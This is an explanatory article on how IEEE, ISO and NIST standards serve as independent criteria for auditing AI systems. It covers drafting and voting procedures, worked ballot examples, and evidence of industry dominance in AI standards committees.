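# IEEE, ISO and NIST standards as independent criteria for auditing AI systems

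## What an audit criterion is and what the three bodies do

An audit criterion is a statement that an auditor checks against evidence. "The chatbot gets at most 5% of test questions wrong" is a criterion, and so is "the company keeps a record of every complaint". Anyone who checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs criteria, and the easiest source is usually the company that built the system. The three usual outside sources are the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes AI standards with its sister body, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

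Outside sources of audit criteria matter because a developer that sets and marks its own test can always pass, even without being dishonest. For example, it can test in the languages its system handles best, or choose a definition of "accurate" after seeing the scores.

NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) addresses this problem. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, had asked companies and campaign groups for their views on AI accountability. It saw real value in self-assessment because developers have access to material that outsiders lack, and in 2024 their internal evaluations were more mature than anything independent evaluators could offer. But a firm may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. IEEE, which sells standards and so had its own interest in the question,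 told the agency that letting developers certify their own software was a clear conflict of interest.

NTIA concluded that for an independent evaluation to count as an audit, it needs one set of criteria for what the system or its maker must satisfy and another for who is qualified to judge. One reason, which the accounting firm PwC gave in comments quoted in NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), is that without accepted standards, readers cannot tell from the word "audit" how much work the auditor did, what it covered, or whether the auditor was qualified. Where no agreed standard exists, NTIA expected auditors to weigh several factors, and it thought it critical that they disclose their scope and method so that others can follow and compare the results.

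### Standards, requirements and guidance

A standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised procedure, that sets out requirements, guidance or methods for repeated use. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI. What an auditor can do with a standard depends largely on where it uses "shall" and where it uses "should".

The word "shall" marks a requirement, which the joint ISO and IEC drafting rules define as an expression of objectively verifiable criteria from which anyone claiming to conform may not deviate (ISO/IEC, 2021). Committees may include only verifiable requirements, and the rules forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong". Wherever possible, drafters must specify performance rather than design. In the rules' example, "The table shall have four wooden legs" describes a design, whereas a requirement that the table pass stated tests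 of stability and strength describes performance.

"Should" marks guidance, which suggests a course of action without ruling out others. ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, says that top management should consider how to communicate the organisation's policies on AI risk to the people concerned. Managers who consider the matter for a minute and then do nothing have not failed anything. Some standards consist of guidance from end to end. ISO 26000, on social responsibility, has no requirements against which an auditor could check or certify an organisation, as ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) explained. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is the US member of ISO.)

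ISO and IEC also publish Technical Reports, which are weaker still because they cannot contain requirements or recommendations. The joint committee's overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI, ISO/IEC TR 24368, is a Technical Report, so an auditor can learn from it but cannot fail anyone for not following it.

Even a "shall" is binding only when a law or contract refers to the document that contains it. A law or contract can also make guidance binding. For example, if a city's purchase contract turns a "should" from ISO/IEC 23894 into a duty, a supplier that fails to follow it breaches the contract.

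ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines an audit as gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements set in advance. The definition does not specify who sets those requirements. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allows audit criteria to include laws, published standards and the organisation's own policies. A company can therefore truthfully say that outsiders audited its AI even if they compared its conduct only with its own rules, so readers of an audit report need to check the criteria before the result.

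### Who checks, and who checks the checker

Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether requirements are met. It has three forms, which differ in who does the assessment. For example, a supplier might sell a city housing office a chatbot that answers tenants' questions about rent support.

- First party: the supplier tests its own chatbot.
- Second party: the housing office, as the customer, sends its own people to examine the supplier.
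- Third party: a body that has no tie to the supplier and no use for the chatbot does the checking.

ISO/IEC still class work as first-party, not third-party, when the supplier hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. The same vocabulary gives consumer-protection regulators as an example of a second party, since they represent users' interests, but ISO lists statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. An auditor's report is better if it states who paid, who controlled the work and who stood to gain instead of relying on the label.

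Certification is a third party's written statement that requirements are met, for example a certificate that a supplier's management of AI conforms to ISO/IEC 42001. When the supplier makes such a statement about itself, it is called a declaration. Neither statement provides a legal guarantee by itself.

Certifiers can themselves be accredited, which means that a recognised body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, has stated that they are competent and impartial. NTIA's second set of criteria, the one for auditors, applies here. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets requirements for bodies that certify management systems of any sort, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that certify the management of AI. Accreditation is optional. ISO advises buyers to look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable, so a certificate may be genuine even if nobody has examined the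 body that issued it.

### Four kinds of criteria

Criteria also differ in what they examine. Some, such as ISO/IEC 42001, concern an organisation's management, meaning its policies, division of responsibility and records. Others concern design and development, as ISO/IEC 5338 does for the life cycle of an AI system. A third type addresses properties of the product itself, such as its error rate or resistance to tampering. ISO/IEC 25059 names properties of this sort in its quality model for AI systems. A fourth type specifies how to run a test so that two laboratories would get comparable numbers. The published records of SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, include all three of these projects and one on how to assess the performance of classification systems (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

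A system can pass some of these and fail others. Suppose the auditor of the housing chatbot uses four criteria, one of each kind, all invented for this example.

| What the auditor examines | Criterion | What the auditor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | The supplier shall name a person responsible for each risk and log every incident | Both are in order | Pass |
| Design process | The team shall consult the people affected before release | It consulted the housing office but no tenants | Fail |
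| Product | The chatbot shall answer at most 5% of test questions wrongly in each language the office serves | 3% wrong in English, 11% in Somali | Fail |
| Method of measurement | Testers shall put the same 400 questions in each language, and two people shall mark every answer independently | They did so | Pass |

The supplier could truthfully advertise the two passes, even though a tenant who asks in Somali about rent support would get a wrong answer about one time in nine. Conversely, a small firm with hardly any paperwork may build a very accurate chatbot and fail only on management.

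The last two rows are easy to confuse. A measurement method produces a number, but somebody still has to decide which number is good enough. NTIA noted that standards may give ways to measure a risk without identifying a threshold beyond which it is unacceptable. Omitting the threshold helps standards keep up with the technology, but it means the public cannot assume that a developer who follows them has managed its risks acceptably. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, told the agency that a standard for bias audits may have to specify how much difference in performance between races or sexes is permissible. Standards bodies hesitate to settle such questions on their own, and NTIA thinks they may not be equipped to. The city or a law would have to set the 5% in the table.

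ISO and IEC generally prefer tests on the finished product to rules about how it is made, with exceptions for things such as pressure vessels. They also bar committees from specifying a product's reliability when no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. No such test exists for much of what people want from AI, which is probably one reason AI standards emphasize management and process. SC 42 took up this problem in October 2019, when it assigned two of its working groups to study how to express requirements and acceptance criteria for AI systems as opposed to traditional ones.

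NTIA's list of questions for an audit covers several kinds of criteria. The questions include whether the system is fit for purpose in the setting where people will use it, and whether the data behind it are of adequate quality. The list also covers the organisation, including whether someone with enough authority and no direct part in the development reviews the system internally. No single standard would cover all of these questions, so an auditor who works from the list has to combine several standards.

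### The three bodies

ISO is a private association under Swiss law with its seat near Geneva. The register extract in onlineinfo.ch's *Organisation internationale de normalisation (ISO)* (2026) gives its legal form as *Verein* (association). ISO's members were 172 national standards bodies in 2024. A company that wants a say in an ISO standard normally works through its own country's body.

ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* reports revenue of 49.9 million Swiss francs for that year. Membership fees brought in 22.6 million. Royalties on standards that members sold came to 14.9 million and ISO's own net sales to 7.0 million, so about 44% of the revenue came from selling documents. Readers pay for these standards, and when NTIA added up the prices of eleven that commenters had mentioned, ten from ISO and IEC and one from IEEE, the total was over 1,700 dollars.

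ISO works with IEC on AI standards through the subcommittee SC 42, which dates from 2017 and has its secretariat at ANSI. Outside organisations can take part in the subcommittee's work as liaisons, and ISO lists IEEE, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation among them. ISO cannot make anyone follow its standards, and it does not issue certificates. The phrase "ISO-certified" is therefore misleading, because it means that a separate certification body has checked the company against an ISO standard. ISO does not let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. It also does not accredit the certification bodies, according to its *How to verify an accredited certification*, since national accreditation bodies do that.

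IEEE is a professional association and non-profit corporation based in the United States, whose members are individual engineers and scientists from around the world. Its income comes largely from conferences and publications, and also from membership dues and sales of standards. The IEEE Standards Association, which produces the standards, also admits companies and other organisations as members. Neither IEEE nor ISO can compel anyone to adopt its standards. Unlike ISO, IEEE runs its own AI certification programme, IEEE CertifAIEd, so it both sets the criteria and is involved in certification.

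NIST is an agency of the US Commerce Department and gets most of its funding from Congress through the federal budget. Unlike IEEE and ISO, it has staff rather than members. It is non-regulatory, so it cannot fine a company or order a product off the market. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's main page on AI, last revised in September 2026, describes its AI work as research, testing and evaluation, producing guidelines and standards, and applying good practice. Its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023, is voluntary, and in it NIST looks to laws and regulations for guidance on how much risk is tolerable.

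NIST does not certify AI systems, but it accredits laboratories through a programme called NVLAP and tests some AI software itself. According to NTIA, it has tested the accuracy of private developers' face recognition software since 2002. The tests measured the algorithms' overall accuracy and found that accuracy differed by race or gender. Each developer gets a score, and whoever buys or regulates the software decides whether that score is good enough.

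### Two senses of "independent"

All three bodies can supply criteria that a given developer did not write, but "independent" has two meanings in this field, and people confuse them. The first is independence from the developer being audited. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, and they require a third party to be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. An auditor can establish most of this from contracts and ownership records.

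The other sense is independence from the industry or government that has a stake in the result. It applies to the people who write the criteria as well as those who apply them, and the definition of a third party does not cover it. Suppose a certifier with no tie to the housing chatbot's supplier checks the chatbot against a standard drafted mostly by employees of the supplier and its competitors. The audit is independent in the first sense but doubtful in the second. If the supplier instead tests its own chatbot against an error limit that tenants' groups drew up, the criterion is independent of the industry, but the supplier is examining itself.

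NTIA's three main caveats about technical standards were that AI standards are immature, that the people who write them are reluctant to set norms, and that industry dominates other stakeholders. The question of industry influence takes a different form at NIST. A face recognition company has no authority over the score NIST gives it, but NIST answers to a department whose mission includes promoting American business.

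## How ISO, IEEE and NIST write their documents

ISO and IEEE put their standards to a vote, while NIST asks the public for comments and then decides for itself. An auditor needs to know which procedure produced a criterion, because it shows who agreed to the wording. The document's stage matters too, because an auditor could fail a company on a draft requirement that is missing from the final version.

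### From proposal to published standard at ISO

In May 2026, ISO told its committees that a single set of procedures would replace the earlier ISO and IEC rules and the separate supplements for ISO, IEC and their joint technical committee (ISO, 2026). The new procedures took effect on 5 October, so any ISO or IEC standard on AI published before then was prepared under older rules.

National standards bodies hold the votes, not companies or individual experts. A body that takes an active part in a committee is a participating member, or P-member, and must vote on every formal question. Observing members receive the papers and may comment. In joint committees such as SC 42, each country has one vote. Liaison organisations, such as Consumers International, have no vote, but the committee should treat their comments like those of a national body.

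ISO/IEC (2026) set out six stages for developing an International Standard, with an optional preliminary stage for subjects that are not yet mature.

| Stage | Document | Time allowed | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12-week vote, sometimes 8 | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and enough of them offering experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | No fixed period | Consensus in the working group |
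| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks for comments | Consensus among P-members, as the chair judges it |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft (DIS at ISO) | 12-week vote | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft (FDIS) | 6-week vote | The same as for the enquiry draft |
| Publication | International Standard | 6 weeks | No further vote |

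Suppose a national body wants a standard for testing chatbots in several languages. It justifies the project on a form, nominates a project leader and supplies at least an outline. Besides the two-thirds majority, the proposal needs five P-members who will vote for it and send experts, or four if the committee has 16 P-members or fewer. A vote against it counts only if it comes with a written justification, though the secretariat is not allowed to judge how good the justification is.

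The experts then write the working draft. Although P-members appoint most of them, the experts act in a personal capacity and do not speak for their countries.

The committee draft gives national bodies their main chance to change the technical content. The committee must respond to every comment, and it may circulate several versions before the chair decides that the members agree. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree, although the rules discourage this where it could compromise consensus or quality.

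National bodies then vote on the enquiry draft. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it, and national bodies vote again, usually on a final draft. Nobody can make technical changes to a final draft, and ISO and IEC keep any comments on it for the next review.

### What "consensus" means

ISO and IEC say that standards need consensus to be widely accepted and used. They define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to consider everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity.

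The committee's leaders decide case by case whether the objectors are an "important" part of the interests concerned. If not, they record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but they can still go ahead if they fail. Under the rules, sustained opposition is not a veto, and a liaison organisation's refusal to give its full backing does not necessarily amount to sustained opposition.

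A consumer group could therefore oppose a draft throughout, and ISO could still publish it as a consensus standard. The group's remedy is to appeal. When the chair is unsure whether the members agree on a revised committee draft, a two-thirds vote of P-members may be enough to move it to the enquiry stage.

### An enquiry ballot worked through

The vote count alone decides an enquiry ballot, so the concept of sustained opposition does not apply. At least two-thirds of the P-members' votes must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all national bodies' votes may be against, including votes from bodies with no active part in the committee. The figures below are invented.

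| P-members | Other national bodies | P-members in favour | All votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 yes, 9 no | 8 yes, 2 no | 70% | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | Fails |
| 21 yes, 9 no | 10 yes | 70% | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | Passes |
| 21 yes, 9 no | None vote | 70% | 9 of 30 (30%) | Fails |
| 19 yes, 11 no | 20 yes | 63.3% | 11 of 50 (22%) | Fails |

The P-members vote the same way in the top three rows, so the countries outside the committee decide the outcome. If none of those countries votes, the one-quarter test raises the threshold from two-thirds to 75%. With nine P-members against, the draft needs at least six yes votes from outside to bring the negatives down to a quarter (9 of 36).

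Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. If two of the eleven negative votes in the top row had no technical comments, the negatives would fall to 9 of 38, or 23.7%, and the draft would pass instead of failing.

The rule also affects which objections a country can usefully make. If a national body's reasons are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact it within two weeks, and any dispute they cannot settle goes to the technical management board. A country that opposes a draft on fairness testing because it thinks parliaments should set the limits would probably need to restate its objection in technical terms.

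When a draft fails, the committee can put a revised version to an eight-week vote or go back to a committee draft. It can also cancel the project or try to publish the text as a lesser document called a Technical Specification.

### Specifications and reports

A Technical Specification suits a subject that is still developing, or a text that could not get enough support to become a full standard. Unlike a Technical Report, it may contain requirements. It needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting in an eight-week ballot, but the one-quarter test does not apply. ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided that none conflicts with an International Standard, so a company could choose the one that suits it best.

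A Publicly Available Specification meets an urgent market need and requires only a simple majority to pass. It may be a document that an outside organisation has already published. It can also contain requirements. Within six years, ISO and IEC must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it. Technical Reports also pass by simple majority. An auditor can therefore tell roughly how much support a document needed from the letters TS, PAS or TR in its number.

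### Ballots at IEEE

At IEEE, engineers or organisations vote, not countries. A standards committee first asks the IEEE SA Standards Board to authorise the project. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, the authorisation lasts four years, though the Board can extend it.

A working group then writes the draft by one of two methods. Under the individual method, people take part based on their own qualifications and experience, and only the group's officers must be IEEE SA members. Everyone must disclose their employer and anyone else who pays for their participation. Under the entity method, the members are organisations such as companies, government agencies and universities, and their representatives may follow their organisation's instructions. An organisation must join IEEE SA to vote. Outsiders may watch the meetings, and speak if the chair lets them, but they do not get copies of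 the draft.

The finished draft goes to a separate balloting group, which is open to members of IEEE SA and to anyone else who pays a fee for that ballot. IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* sets the conditions for a valid result:

- No interest category, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the group.
- At least 75% of the group must return a ballot, and abstentions count as returns.
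- Fewer than 30% of the returned ballots may be abstentions.
- At least 75% of the votes that count must be in favour. Abstentions do not count here, nor do votes against the draft without comments.

In a hypothetical voting group of 60 people, each category can have at most 20 members. If 48 of them vote, the return is 80%. Suppose 32 approve the draft, ten reject it with comments, two reject it without comments and four abstain. Approval is then 32 of 42, or 76.2%, and the draft passes. If the two who rejected it without comments had commented, approval would have been 32 of 44, or 72.7%, and the draft would have failed.

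The one-third limit prevents any single category from approving a draft alone, but a category can still block one. If all 60 people vote and 20 producers oppose the draft, approval cannot exceed 66.7%. IEEE also prohibits dominance by any category, person or organisation, and usually remedies it by combining the dominating parties' votes into one.

People who vote against a draft should propose wording that would change their minds. The group that handles comments must consider each one and explain its decision whenever it does not accept a comment as written. It must also make a reasonable attempt to resolve the objections behind negative votes. Substantive changes and unresolved objections then go back to the voters in a recirculation ballot, which lasts at least ten days. The voters see each objection word for word, with the objector's name and the group's reply, and they can change their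 votes.

Once a draft has 75% approval, later comments may address only the parts that changed, the parts those changes affect and the parts still in dispute. The group can leave anything else for a future revision, even a real defect that somebody noticed late.

The public can take part without voting. A 60-day public review starts when the first ballot opens. Anyone may buy the draft and comment on it, and the group must reply to the comments.

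At IEEE, consensus means 75% approval and the completion of all required recirculations. At the Standards Board, 75% of the voting members present must then approve publication. The Board's approval indicates that the project followed the rules and that the Board considered the unresolved objections. Appeals to the Board can concern only procedure, so technical disagreements have to go to the committee that made the decision.

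IEEE offers no interpretations of its standards, so an auditor who finds a "shall" ambiguous has to choose a reading and disclose it. Under the new ISO and IEC rules, certification bodies and testing laboratories can ask a committee for a clarification. Once the responsible group accepts the request, it has four weeks to answer. The answer may explain a requirement but cannot add to it or change it.

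### Comments without a vote at NIST

NIST has no members who vote on its documents. It usually starts from a government instruction or its own request for information, publishes a draft, collects comments and issues a final text. In a notice in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, NIST (2024) invited comments on four drafts that followed from a presidential order on AI. One of them applied the AI RMF to generative AI. Comments were due by 2 June 2024, and NIST warned that it might not consider late ones.

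The procedure was much the same in late 2026. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced another draft, NIST AI 200-2, on how an organisation can build its own evaluations. That draft was open for comment until 6 October.

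Anyone can comment on NIST's drafts without paying or joining anything, so its procedure is the easiest of the three for a tenants' group or a single researcher to take part in. But nobody outside the agency can block a text, even if every commenter objects to it.

Searches for recent drafts should include "SI" as well as "AI", because Executive Order 14434 directs US agencies to write "super intelligence". NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) defines the term as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans, so a document that uses it is not necessarily limited to extremely capable systems.

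### The zero drafts project

NIST also tries to get its work into the voting procedures of other bodies. In March 2025 it launched a pilot project to write "zero drafts", full preliminary standards that it prepares with public input and then offers to a standards body. NIST said that AI standards take too long to develop and that they need knowledge from many people who do not usually sit on committees, including people whom AI systems affect. Solving both problems at once is hard because consulting more people normally takes more time.

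NIST consults widely before the formal procedure starts. It proposes topics, publishes an outline of the chosen ones, uses the responses to write a draft and revises that draft after more comments. The standards body then receives a detailed text along with the proposal for a new project.

The pilot covers two topics. One is testing and evaluation, and NIST took comments on its outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), until 12 September 2025. The other is documentation, meaning the information that developers publish about their models and datasets. NIST took comments on that outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025), until 17 October.

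The documentation project was the first to produce a full draft. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026) sets out templates for describing models and datasets consistently. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), NIST thinks they could be especially useful to organisations that lack the resources to design their own. The templates are guidance rather than requirements, since they list items that documentation "should or could" include.

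Comments closed on 16 September 2026. NIST planned one more revision, possibly the last, before submitting the text to a standards body, and said it might still use late comments in that later work. NIST describes zero drafts as its own proposals and expects the standards body's formal procedure to change them. Until a standards body adopts a zero draft, an auditor who uses it should call it a NIST proposal, not a standard.

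### How long the work takes

The comment period and votes for an ISO standard take 38 weeks if every stage runs for its normal length, not counting drafting. Under the new rules, the central office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, although an International Standard can have one extension of up to 12 months.

In practice, the work can take about five years. ISO began work on ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, in 2005 and published it in November 2010. At that pace, the project would now reach the limit even with the extension. IEEE authorised work on IEEE 7000, on ethical concerns in system design, in June 2016 and published it in September 2021. NIST completed the AI RMF much faster, in about 18 months. It issued a request for information in July 2021, published two drafts in 2022 and released the final text in January 2023.

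NIST can publish even faster when a document only reports what people think. It held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026 and announced the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), on 2 November. The report covers current practice, gaps in that practice, and areas for future work.

It is too early to say whether zero drafts save time. The documentation draft took about 16 months from the launch of the project, and at that point no standards body had begun its own procedure. If the text went to ISO, it could spend another three years there. The project will save time only if the early consultation leaves the committee much less to argue about.

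### Checks to make on any standard

Before relying on a standard, a reader can check five things about it.

- **Stage.** The letters CD, DIS or FDIS in an ISO number mark a draft, as does a P before an IEEE number. NIST puts "initial public draft" on the title page or in the title. An audit report that uses a draft should give its date, since the next version may differ.
- **Edition.** The year matters as much as the number. ISO and IEC can publish up to two separate amendments to a document before they must issue a new edition, so the auditor and the company should agree on which text applies.
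- **Ballot record.** ISO and IEC send the result of an enquiry ballot to the national bodies, and an outside reader may have to ask one of them for it. An IEEE standard states whether individuals or organisations voted on it. After approval, IEEE can also supply a list of the balloting group with each member's affiliation and interest category. NIST documents have no ballot record.
- **Comment record.** The report on an ISO enquiry ballot reproduces the comments with the secretariat's observations on each. At IEEE, the file that goes to the Standards Board includes the unresolved objections and the replies to them. Comments on NIST's zero drafts become part of the public record. These records can show whether anyone raised the problem that worries the reader, and what the drafters did about it.
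- **Review date.** From May 2027, ISO and IEC committees will work with a "stability date", the end of the period in which they expect a document to stay unchanged. It can be at most five years away for a first edition, but each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. An AI standard confirmed in 2030 could therefore stand unchanged until 2042, unless the committee chose to revise it sooner. IEEE standards have a ten-year life, or three years if IEEE issued them for trial use.

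## Who writes the criteria and how independent they are

Industry is the largest group in every AI standards committee whose members campaigners have managed to count. This casts doubt on the committees' independence from the industry that has a stake in the result. NIST has a different weakness, because the administration in office can order it to change a text.

The best evidence on who writes AI standards comes from JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It writes standards to support the European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Many of its company experts also sit on SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and JTC 21 reuses some of SC 42's texts.

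### What the membership counts show

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members. The most detailed count of them is in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whom colleagues or conference biographies described as members.

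Of the 143 people they found, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among them, while most European companies had one.

The list is incomplete. The European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). If there were exactly 200, including all 143 on the list, companies and consultancies could make up anywhere from 39% to 68% of them, and civil society from 6.5% to 35%, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants have a commercial reason to advertise such work, so the list may overrepresent them.

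In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry made up the majority of the membership and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. In February 2026, however, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

The two statements may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list count as independents, 54 of the 143 people represent industry and the other 62% come from elsewhere. The Commission did not define "independents" or say how many experts had answered. The full results are on a platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check whether this explains the difference. The combined figure does not show how many experts came from civil society alone.

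National standards bodies hold the votes in JTC 21, and each agrees its position in a national "mirror committee". Corporate Europe Observatory also counted the members of three of these committees.

| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people found) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
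| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2 people (2%) |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 30 people (58%) | No figure | No figure |

Membership figures also don't reliably show who does the work. An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people follow the committee in practice and at most five write the standards. One active consumer expert or company could therefore have more influence than the percentages suggest.

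### SC 42 and IEEE

Less is known about SC 42. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the most recent figures for ISO and IEC come from a 2004 study, 13 years before the subcommittee existed. In that study, industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%. People who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 said JTC 21 was more diverse and that nearly all participants at the international level came from large technology companies.

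In early 2025 the chair of SC 42 was a vice president of Huawei's research arm. The convenors of its working groups, who decide whether their groups have reached consensus, included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. JTC 21's published work programme named editors for seven ISO and IEC standards, and six of the seven worked for companies.

A reader can check the independence of IEEE standards one at a time. IEEE supplies a list of the balloting group, which shows who voted but not who wrote the draft, so the reader also needs the names and employers of the working group's members.

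### Why companies outnumber everyone else

Standards work takes years, and experts typically pay their own travel and hotel costs. They usually also need to join a national standards body, which charges a fee. A large company can treat all this as a business expense, but a tenants' group that wanted a say in how auditors test housing chatbots would have to find the money and spare someone from other work.

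The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, based *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) on interviews and a workshop with standards experts and civil society groups. Most of the experts described barriers that could keep civil society from participating meaningfully, including the time required, the opacity and complexity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. The institute warned that its sample was small, partly because it could not find out who the committee's experts were. Few people at the workshop felt confident enough to contribute, since they did not know European standardisation or AI well.

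For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended meetings of the European standards committee JTC 21 and interviewed 16 experts. The experts' experiences differed with the kind of organisation they came from, but they agreed that the procedures were hard to understand and that too few people were available to work on AI standards. Mélanie Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), adds that experts from large companies tended to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money and were often frustrated.

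These studies are small, but even the committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the campaigners that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, however hard those groups try. Companies could therefore dominate even if no one tries to keep others out.

National delegations add to the advantage, because a company with branches in several countries can join each country's standards body and send experts through all of them. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions, and it then emerged that "they all have the same line manager". A former employee of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had also seen experts from different countries defend the same company's comments.

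This can distort consensus. Suppose seven experts from seven countries want to weaken a rule on testing chatbots in minority languages, and one consumer expert objects. A convenor who sees only names and countries will think seven delegations seem to agree, although six of the seven experts may add no independent view. Consultants make this harder to detect because they do not have to declare their clients publicly.

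Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, so an employer cannot simply dictate it. But the role gives a person more say in what that position will be and how firmly to defend it.

### A seat without a vote

EU law gives small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests a right to representation in European standards work, and one organisation represents each. ANEC, which represents consumers, can join JTC 21's discussions and help build consensus but cannot vote, as its staff explained in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*.

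The EU pays these organisations to take part. According to the European Commission, average annual grants are about €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery, not only AI. An ETUC representative said that following the process and collecting members' comments was a full-time job.

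Human rights organisations are not one of the four categories, though some participate by other routes. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the EU to widen the categories, fund more individual experts and set up a central hub to support civil society groups. A hub could at least help new groups learn the procedures. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents.

None of the four organisations automatically gets a place at ISO or IEC, and taking part there as well would roughly double the cost. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO and IEC texts. Groups that could not afford to take part in ISO and IEC were therefore absent when others set many of the definitions.

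### Whether membership changes the text

Membership figures show who could shape a standard, but not who did. The best-documented case is ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee edited in SC 42. In its answer to the campaigners, the European Commission objected that the standard treats risk as risk to the organisation. The AI Act, by contrast, is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

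For example, if a hiring tool wrongly rejects disabled applicants, the company can weigh the risk of a fine and bad publicity against the money the tool saves, but the applicants lose the chance of a job and get nothing from the savings. An expert who worked in both committees told the campaigners that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered using it to support a law. The dispute over the standard delayed JTC 21's work on quality management by more than a year.

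This does not prove that Microsoft wrote the definition to suit itself. ISO and IEC expect their standards to use a common definition of risk, so the editor may have been following that expectation. But a committee with more members representing job applicants would probably have questioned the definition sooner.

The same expert blamed industry lobbying for the number of ISO and IEC texts on AI that contain only recommendations, since requirements cost companies money. This is one anonymous person's view, and Hallensleben made the milder point that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. Gornet argues that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid difficult choices about values. All three explanations could be true, and in any case auditors have more recommendations and fewer requirements to work with.

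Companies also disagree with one another. Gornet recounts that in 2006 ISO and IEC adopted a format for office documents backed by IBM, and that Microsoft then promoted its own format there. Microsoft's draft failed at first but passed in 2008, amid accusations of vote buying and of packing committees with supporters. Such rivalry limits what any one company can do, but it doesn't help the public much when all the rivals would benefit from a weaker rule, as they might if the rule required a costly test for bias.

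### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the complaint was against the Commission, which had asked them to write the standards. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants named their clients, and called for public minutes and working documents and a better balance of interests.

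The European Commission replied that it could not release the affiliations because it did not have them. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs that person. Under the code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission also argued that a court ruling on public access to finished standards did not extend to minutes and agendas, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal.

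CEN and CENELEC answered in an annex that their rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, but that anyone can comment on a finished draft through a national member during the public enquiry. They had also set up a website and a newsletter about the AI work, which they said was more than they usually did for other standards.

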